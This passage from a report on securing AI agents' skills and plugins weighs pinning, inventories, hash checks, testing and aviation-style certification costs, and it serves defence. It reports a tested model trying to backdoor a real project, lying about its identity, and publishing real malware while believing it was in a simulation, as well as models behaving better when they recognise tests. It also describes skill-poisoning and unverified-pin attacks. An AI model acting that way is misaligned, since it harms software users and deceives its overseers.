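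A company that had approved the skill on July 8 and refused all later changes would have kept the clean version. One that first reviewed it on July 12 would have had to find the malicious instructions itself. An inventory would have helped both companies afterwards, because users who had installed the skills still had to delete them by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*.

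#### The pins that nobody checked

Pinning is the usual defence against such changes. On September 17, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the commit that a marketplace had pinned but did not check that the files they installed came from it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the agent reported that it had installed the reviewed version. If automatic updates were on, this could happen without any action by the user.

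Attackers do gain control of repositories. AIR had earlier counted 925 skills whose maintainers had lost control of their repositories, and it estimated that these takeovers affected 134,000 agents. AIR had a commercial reason to stress the danger, because it sells a marketplace that it says the September flaw doesn't affect. But Anthropic and OpenAI both fixed the flaw in their agents, which supports the finding.

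Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the repair as a single line of code. After fetching a plugin, the agent compares the copy on disk with the pinned commit and stops if they differ. On September 27, Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages (*Plugin4Shell*, 2026).

| Agent | Fix | What the vendor's pages showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released June 16 | Release notes did not mention the fix |
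| OpenAI Codex | Version 0.146.0 | Changelog listed a new check of plugin commits |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No matching changelog entry |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google was retiring the product for most users |

Digital Matters also found no CVE number for the flaw. CVE numbers identify flaws in public vulnerability databases, so a company that checked its SBOMs against those databases would not have learned that its copy of Claude Code was affected. An engineer who read the release notes to decide when to update would not have learned this either.

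Aviation's rules for loading software address the gap between approving a component and running it, since they require that someone be able to verify what is in the equipment after the load. For an agent, that person would have to check the loaded files, because a version label can look correct even when the files differ from those approved.

#### Which positions the incidents support

| Practice | June: linked page changed | July: cloned skills changed | September: pins not verified |
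|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed configuration | Works if the baseline includes a copy of the page and blocks the original | Works if the company approved a clean version | Works only if someone checks the installed files |
| Inventory | Shows which agents have the skill, but not what they read | Shows which machines need cleaning | May list the pinned version when another is installed |
| Controlled fetching | Works if the network rules block the page | Works if the company keeps its own clean copy | A private copy works, but a pin to the author's repository may not |
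| Run-time checks | A hash of the skill misses the change, but a sandbox can limit the harm | A hash check at each load detects the change | A hash check at each load detects the swap |

The incidents suggest that a company is better protected if it keeps its own copy of each component and compares that copy with the approved hash whenever the agent loads it. A fixed configuration also needs this check, because the software may change while its records stay the same.

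Some approvals apply to a location, regardless of what it contains. In *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, Antunovic reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI remember when a user trusts a project folder and apply that trust in every later session. Researchers raised this with the vendors, and all three closed the report without a fix. Antunovic accepts that the behaviour is intended.

An agent could ask for approval again only when a file that can start a program changes. This would address the vendors' reasonable concern that files in a project change all day and users would soon approve every prompt without reading it. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, reports that the Shai-Hulud family of malware has altered Claude Code settings that can start a program, and that such changes can remain after the package that made them is removed. The manufacturer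 should therefore hash the agent's settings files along with its components.

### Do approved components stay acceptable together?

Suppose a reviewer approves each of an agent's 40 components separately, and every component still matches its hash. The components form 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2), and the reviewer may not have considered any of them. Updating one component affects 39 pairs. The components also form 9,880 groups of three.

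Two well-made skills could be unsafe together in the invoice agent. The accounting skill lets the agent pay any account in the ledger, because its developers assumed that a clerk checks each account before entering it. Another consultancy's skill for supplier records has the agent copy new bank details from emails into the ledger, because its developers assumed that someone checks an account before paying it. With both skills installed, the agent can pay an account number taken from an email without anyone having checked the number.

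SIGIL, the skill-loading system described earlier, might block this if the agent used both skills in one task, because by default it grants only the permissions that both skills declare. But the agent might use them in separate tasks, updating the ledger on Monday and paying the invoice on Thursday. Having a clerk confirm every change of bank details by phone would work in either case.

Attackers can also use skills that each look harmless but cause harm when combined. Zenity Labs found a related problem in the cloned Paperclip skills, some of which referred agents to another skill with malicious setup instructions. A reviewer who read one of these skills without following its references could have missed those instructions.

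Ordinary plugins contain similar chains. Red Hat (2026) points out that a skill may invoke a command that calls a script, which then contacts an MCP server. The user has agreed to install the plugin but not to each of these steps.

Harm can also build up without an attacker. Lotfi and colleagues describe an agent that divides capacity on a 5G network and gradually lowers the priority of the part reserved for public safety. Each change passes its own check, but together they cause the network to miss a required recovery time.

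A fixed configuration has its clearest advantage on the combination problem, because the manufacturer can load the exact set of components it plans to use and test them together. An agent that can choose any three of 40 approved components from a private mirror has 9,880 possible sets, most of which nobody will ever test. Even if every component's approval is sound, the owner may still be unsure about the set the agent picks.

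Even with a fixed configuration, the tests find only the clashes that their cases trigger. If the manufacturer tested old invoices and no supplier in the sample had changed banks, it would miss the problem with bank details. An inventory that records data flows could show that text from emails now reaches the ledger and that the payment tool reads account numbers from the ledger, which should prompt an engineer to write the missing test.

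The owner can also let fewer components interact. If the owner divides the 40 components among four agents with ten each, each agent has 45 pairs, for a total of 180. The connections between the agents need a separate review, but the owner can restrict what passes through them. For example, the agent that reads emails might send only a supplier number and an amount to the agent that makes payments. As with partitioning in aircraft, this restriction does not stop the email agent from sending the wrong amount.

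### Does identity predict behaviour?

For aircraft software, confirming that a program is the approved one is good evidence of how it will behave, because the results of tracing and coverage still apply when the same program runs on the same computer.

An identical hash is much weaker evidence that an approval still holds when the component contains instructions in plain language. Suppose the accounting skill includes the line "Query unusual invoices before paying them." One model might query any invoice that is 30 per cent above the supplier's average, while another might query only invoices in an unexpected currency. The skill's hash is the same in both cases. Tracing the line to a company rule does not show how a model will interpret it. Test coverage does not help much either, since a test can confirm that the model read the line without showing what it will do with the next invoice.

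Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 malicious skill files on two coding agents in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026), as reported in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026). The attacks succeeded 95.5 to 96.1 per cent of the time on Gemini CLI and 71.6 to 74.0 per cent on Qwen Code. The difference of more than 20 percentage points must come largely from the agents, though these figures do not separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it.

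The results cover only malicious files, so they don't show how much two agents would differ on an ordinary accounting skill. They are still a good reason to approve a skill only for use with a particular agent and model. The FAA similarly approves software as part of a specific product.

The problem is greater for model weights. A hash can confirm that the document classifier's weights haven't changed since last month, but nobody can work out from the weights how it will sort every invoice.

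An agent's model may also change from one request to the next. Lotfi and colleagues describe routers, which choose a model for each request based on factors such as cost, speed and capability. If the manufacturer tested its agent with one model and the router sends a difficult invoice to another, the test results may not apply. Lotfi and colleagues note that existing provenance frameworks do not cover routers. The manufacturer should either turn routing off or extend the approved configuration to cover the router, its settings and every model it can choose.

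#### What testing a fixed version adds

Testing a model can reveal behaviour that no hash or signature would show. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the model spent 34 hours trying to insert malicious code into a real project and used a false identity when challenged.

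Tests can also put a limit on an error rate. The invoice agent handled all 2,000 old invoices correctly in the earlier example. If its true error rate were 0.15 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 2,000 invoices without a mistake:

(1 − 0.0015)^2,000 ≈ 0.05

The manufacturer can therefore be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.15 per cent. At that rate, the agent would make about nine mistakes in 6,000 invoices. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one mistake in 10,000, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 invoices without an error.

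This calculation assumes that the test invoices resemble the real ones and that mistakes occur independently. It doesn't cover an attacker who keeps changing an invoice until the agent makes a mistake. To test for that, the manufacturer needs people or software that try to make the agent fail. If they find no weakness, the manufacturer still can't put a comparable limit on the error rate.

The manufacturer can test a skill by running the same invoices with and without it and comparing the results. Repeating each run shows how much of the difference is random. The same method can reveal a conflict between two skills if the manufacturer tests each one alone and then both together.

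Testing can also find malicious components. Zenity (2026) announced a free service that runs skills in a contained environment and watches what they do. Zenity says this approach found dozens of malicious skills that had escaped static checks, which examine files without running them. This is the company's account of its own service, but the approach did expose the cloned Paperclip skills. AIR's June skill would probably have passed if tested before AIR changed the linked page, because a good test result is useful only as long as the tested content stays the same.

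A model may also behave differently in a test. Trent describes an Anthropic cybersecurity evaluation in which an isolation failure gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet. The model published a malicious package on the Python registry, and 15 real systems ran it. It had written in its reasoning that publishing real malware would be inappropriate, but it continued because it believed it was still in a simulation.

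A test can also make a model look safer than it is, if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often than Claude Mythos 5 when researchers replayed the July scenario. The newer models also identified the scenario as a test more often, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

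Behavioural evidence supports keeping the configuration fixed, because the owner then knows which version the results describe. It also supports run-time limits, because even a long series of successful tests leaves some risk of a serious mistake.

### What would settle each question

For files on the customer's own machine, an independent laboratory could test whether the reviewed content is what runs by giving each agent a component that does not match its approved hash and seeing whether the agent refuses it. It would repeat the test for every new release and publish the results, so customers would not have to rely on release notes. For linked pages, the agent's software could hash what it reads and compare the result with the hash of the reviewed copy. Remote services are harder to check because the customer would need trustworthy evidence from the vendor's machine of which program answered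 each call.

Researchers could measure how often approved components clash by running several hundred separately approved skills alone, in pairs and in larger groups on the same tasks. They would count how often an agent breaks a rule with a whole group but not with any smaller part of it. Even a low rate could matter. If one pair in 1,000 clashes, and clashes occur independently, an agent with 40 components has about a 54 per cent chance of containing at least one bad pair, compared with about 4 per cent for an agent with ten. Companies could test pairs as they approve components if most harmful combinations turned out to be pairs, but they would have more reason to test only complete configurations if many involved larger groups.

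Whether a tested version behaves as expected has to be checked separately for each deployment. Before the invoice agent goes into service, the manufacturer can write down the error rate that its tests predict. Clerks can then check a random sample of real payments for several months without seeing the agent's reasoning. If the predicted and observed error rates agree for several versions in a row, the manufacturer has good reason to rely on its tests for that job. If the observed rate is higher, the test invoices may be unrepresentative, or the model may be recognising the tests. The manufacturer can investigate by mixing test invoices into the agent's normal work, with the payment tool set to record those payments without sending money.

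## What strict assurance costs and who can bear it

Most of the safeguards described so far require someone to read, test or compare something, and to repeat that work whenever a component changes. A company that can't afford the work will skip it, so whether a practice is usable depends largely on its cost.

### What aviation pays

In *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations*, Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues (2016) looked for a cheaper alternative to DO-178B on behalf of the FAA. They compared DO-178B with standards from other safety-critical industries, including space and medical systems, and found nothing better.

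Brat's *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems*, a NASA paper from the 2010s, estimates that verification and validation account for 75 per cent of the cost of developing the software for a new airliner. It attributes this mostly to DO-178B's heavy reliance on testing.

That 75 per cent includes testing that any careful developer of flight software would do, so it is not the cost of compliance. AFuzion, a consultancy, estimates that DO-178B added 20 to 40 per cent to the initial cost of developing avionics. AFuzion's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* compares certified software with medium-quality work, such as good financial or consumer programs, so a company that starts from lower quality would pay more. Consultancies that sell help with certification also have a reason to make the increase look manageable.

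*Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports a survey of 300 people in the US aviation industry, conducted for the FAA. The answers are old, but they show which costs engineers thought were justified.

| Activity | Called its cost substantial or prohibitive | Would do the same or almost as much without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing requirements | 55% | 66% |
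| Quality assurance | 32% | 73% |
| Qualifying tools | 40% | Under 37% |

Tracing was expensive, but most respondents would have kept doing it anyway. They were much less willing to keep qualifying tools, although many with experience of it found errors that way.

Costs per line of code vary widely. Synopsys' *Coverity Risk Mitigation for DO-178C*, a vendor's paper from 2018 or later, puts certification at $25 to $100 a line, and possibly twice that for the most critical code. One Level A flight-control project from 2013 to 2017 took about 270,000 hours for roughly 170,000 lines, or 1.6 hours a line. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $160 a line, including writing the code. The project took 42 per cent more work than planned.

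Good cost figures for each software level are hard to find. AFuzion calls it a myth that the largest jump in software cost comes between Levels B and A. This fits the number of objectives, which rises most between Levels D and C. A company probably saves the most money by designing its system so that a component can stay at Level D.

At Synopsys' rates, certifying a file reader with 20,000 lines of code would cost between $500,000 and $2 million. The invoice agent's owner could use that money to pay a clerk for many years to open the unusual files. The certification evidence would also cover only one version of the reader.

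### Proofs and security certificates

Some developers go further than testing and prove mathematically that their code does what its specification requires. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the small core of an operating system that controls everything else). Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, reports that the design, code, documentation and proof took about 25 person-years. That total includes a lot of new research and tools, and the group thinks it could repeat the work in less than ten.

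microkerneldude (2016), in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, a blog post from the seL4 team, gives a total of less than $400 a line, leaving out one-off spending on tools and proof libraries. For comparison, Trustworthy Systems cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for level 6 of Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products. That would come to about $8.7 million for seL4.

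The seL4 project points out that Common Criteria requires formal modelling only at the top two of its seven levels, and only down to the design. The seL4 proof also covers the code, so it seems to provide stronger evidence for less money, although this comparison comes from the people who wrote the proof and sets their own costs against a rule of thumb for Common Criteria costs.

For agents, the kernel's small size, only about 8,700 lines, matters more than the cost per line. Proof suits a small, stable program that everything else depends on. In the invoice agent, that might be the code that enforces the payment limits. If it had 500 lines, a proof at seL4's rate would cost up to $200,000, which a large company might pay once but a small one probably would not.

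### What SBOM rules add

Reliable figures for the cost of SBOM rules are scarce. Tools can generate SBOMs automatically, so the cost depends mainly on how many a company must maintain and how much work they create.

DoD, GSA and NASA's proposed rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023), would require US government contractors to keep a current SBOM for every piece of software they use on a contract, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Pair of Major Cybersecurity Rules for Government Contracts*. A contractor with 200 programs, each updated monthly, would need 2,400 SBOMs a year.

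The follow-up work is harder to automate. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, scanners that read accurate SBOMs produced 113 warnings, and nine were real. If an engineer spends half an hour on each warning, reviewing them all would take about 56 hours, or more than six hours per real problem. First checking whether each project calls the faulty code would cut the total to 21 hours.

### The yearly bill for one agent

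Suppose an agent has 40 components, each component has a new version every 14 days, and a person spends three hours reviewing each version. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how the work grows:

40 components × 26 updates a year = 1,040 reviews

1,040 reviews × 3 hours = 3,120 hours

That is about two people's full-time work for a single agent. Three hours is also a modest allowance, enough for a reviewer to read the changes, compare the permissions and run a few tests, but not enough to produce anything close to DO-178C evidence.

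| Change to the example | Reviews a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,040 | 3,120 |
| Ten components | 260 | 780 |
| One update per component each quarter | 160 | 480 |
| Quarterly updates that take six hours each to review | 160 | 960 |
| A scanner sends 38 per cent of updates to a person | About 400 | About 1,200 |
| Ten components and quarterly updates | 40 | 120 |

Removing components is the safest way to save time, because it also leaves fewer combinations that could go wrong. Accepting updates only once a quarter saves more time than cutting to ten components if each review still takes three hours, but less if the additional changes make each review take six. Urgent security fixes can't wait for the next quarter, so the total review time on a quarterly schedule would be higher.

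The table doesn't include tests of the whole agent. If an engineer needs two hours to run a full set and read the results, testing after every update would add 2,080 hours a year. Grouping the updates into one new baseline every two weeks would require only 26 sets a year, or 52 hours.

#### A scan of 107 skills and plugins

The 38 per cent in the table comes from a scan by Workloft, a company that runs a fleet of agents. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how Workloft ran NVIDIA's free scanner, SkillSpector, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, with the scanner's optional language model turned off. The scan took a little over five minutes.

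Workloft reviewed the scanner's 276 serious alerts by hand and found that none of the flagged items was malicious. Seven alerts were accurate, including four about older skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly. The other 269 (97.5 per cent) were false alarms, some of them triggered by skills that quoted "ignore previous instructions" to warn the agent against obeying such text. At five minutes per alert, reviewing all 276 would take 23 hours.

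Workloft then planted ten malicious skills, and the scanner blocked nine when set to stop anything with a serious alert. It allowed a JavaScript file that sent the agent's environment variables to a remote server, because it rated that behaviour only a medium risk. The scanner's default verdict, which uses an overall risk score, would have let four of the ten through.

The strict setting would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items, hence the 38 per cent. That share would probably fall over time, since Workloft's daily scan reports only findings that nobody has reviewed. But the saving in the example depends on letting about 640 updates a year go in without human review, and the scanner might miss some malicious ones. Ten planted skills are too few to estimate how many, especially as real attackers can test their skills against the same free scanner.

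#### Sharing the work

A company with 20 employees cannot assign two of them to review one agent's components. In the 1999 survey, Hayhurst and colleagues found that companies with many approvals attributed less cost to quality assurance than companies with few, perhaps because they spread the same staff and systems over more projects. Large companies will probably have the same advantage with agents.

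Smaller companies could share reviews. Suppose a registry does two of the three hours of review for each update on behalf of 100 customers, and each customer spends the remaining hour checking that the component suits its own agent. Each customer's share of the work would fall from 3,120 hours to about 1,060. Of the aviation engineers who had qualified tools, 83 per cent supported a similar idea, a national repository of those tools. But someone has to pay the registry's reviewers, and the volunteers who maintain many packages would struggle to afford it.

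### Whether AI will make evidence cheaper

AI can now produce very large formal proofs quickly. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents directed by its staff finished the work in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments. If agents can do similar work on software, a proof like seL4's may no longer take years.

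Proofs can also make updates cheaper. Heimdahl and colleagues report that Airbus and Dassault Aviation cut maintenance costs when they replaced some tests with formal verification, because engineers could rerun the verification after a change instead of rewriting and repeating tests. These savings could matter more for agents, whose components change often.

AI is also good at recovering source code. Hobbyists use it to rebuild the code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that games suit AI agents because software can automatically check the result against the original. A company could use the same method to examine a plugin whose maker supplies only compressed code.

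Neither achievement is certification evidence yet. Axiom Math's agents had an agreed theorem to prove, but the owner of a payment program must first decide what the program should do. A rule such as "never pay the same invoice twice" leaves open whether a corrected invoice with a new number is the same one. If the owner gets this wrong, the program can still pay a duplicate even when it has been proved to follow the rule. Heimdahl and colleagues warn that mistaken assumptions or simplifications can make formal verification misleading. An applicant would also have to show that the proof checker was reliable, though perhaps not the AI that wrote the proof, since the checker examines its output.

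Rebuilt source code reproduces the finished program, including its faults, but does not show what the program was for. An AI could write the missing requirements, but the applicant would have to show that it had understood the code's intent, because Romanski and colleagues would not allow requirements translated from code with little understanding of that intent. One test would be to give an AI the original code from Verocel's 13 projects and count how many of the 2,064 serious problems it finds.

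That test should include the problems people found by accident. Heimdahl and colleagues suggest that automation may remove some of the informal checking that skilled engineers do while working on something else. In Verocel's records, engineers found about 8 per cent of the serious problems (168) by noticing a fault outside the item they were working on.

Earlier automation did best where an error had an exact definition. Brat describes IKOS, a NASA program that checks whether code could write past the end of a block of memory. In tests on seven programs, mostly flight controllers, IKOS settled every check in four of them and left 6 to 11 per cent undecided in the other three. A malicious instruction in a skill has no exact definition. An AI reviewer might recognise one that a simple scanner would miss, but the skill could contain text written to mislead the reviewer.

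People may remain the constraint even if AI does the searching. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports on the security firm VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so only about 4 per cent had a recorded fix. Some of the reports may have been recent, and a company that pays its own engineers might do better than volunteers. The backlog measures how quickly projects deal with reports, not whether any component is fit for its job, so it isn't certification evidence.

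AI could also add to the work. If it halves the time for each review but helps maintainers release twice as many versions, the total review time in the example stays at 3,120 hours. For now, AI seems more likely to reduce the work of producing and repeating evidence than the work of deciding what the evidence has to show.

### Grading agents by consequence

DO-178C bases the amount of evidence it requires on the worst effect a failure could have, and a company could grade its agents the same way. The standard's levels describe harm to an aircraft and the people in it, so the matches below are only rough.

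| Agent | Worst likely result of a mistake | Nearest level | What the owner might require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts reminders that a clerk reads and sends | The clerk has to rewrite a letter | E | Approved sources, automatic scans, a sandbox and a record of each run |
| Pays invoices within fixed limits | The company loses up to €100,000 in a day | C | All of the above, a frozen baseline, human review of every update and a separate program that enforces the limits |
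| Operates a metal press | A worker dies | A | Independent checks of every part, and a separate safety controller that the agent cannot override |

DO-178C requires nothing at Level E, but the drafting agent needs some controls because a malicious skill could use even a harmless agent to steal passwords. The owner therefore has to consider what the agent can access as well as its job. Most of the controls in the first row run automatically, so even a small company could afford them.

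The limits save the paying agent's owner a good deal of money. Without them, the owner would need evidence closer to Level B or A. With ten components and quarterly updates, the reviews would take about 120 hours a year, and tests and urgent fixes would add to that. That much work is reasonable for an agent that handles thousands of payments.

Grading still requires judgement. Krodel discussed a sliding scale for bought-in aircraft software, based on the harm its failure could cause, but warned that assessors would struggle to apply it consistently. A company can reduce this inconsistency by setting thresholds beforehand, such as a sum of money or any chance of injury.

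An agent built on a language model could not meet Level A today, and EASA will not initially accept machine learning at Levels A or B. The press therefore needs a conventional controller that stops the press whenever the guard is open or the force is too high. The controller would need the Level A evidence, which is more practical to produce for a small program that rarely changes. If the controller blocks every dangerous movement, the worst the agent can do is waste metal or damage a tool, and the owner can assign the agent a much lower level.

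The owner should also grade an agent by what people do with its output. If the drafting agent writes instructions for locking the press before someone reaches inside, a mistake in them could kill a worker even though the agent isn't connected to the machine.
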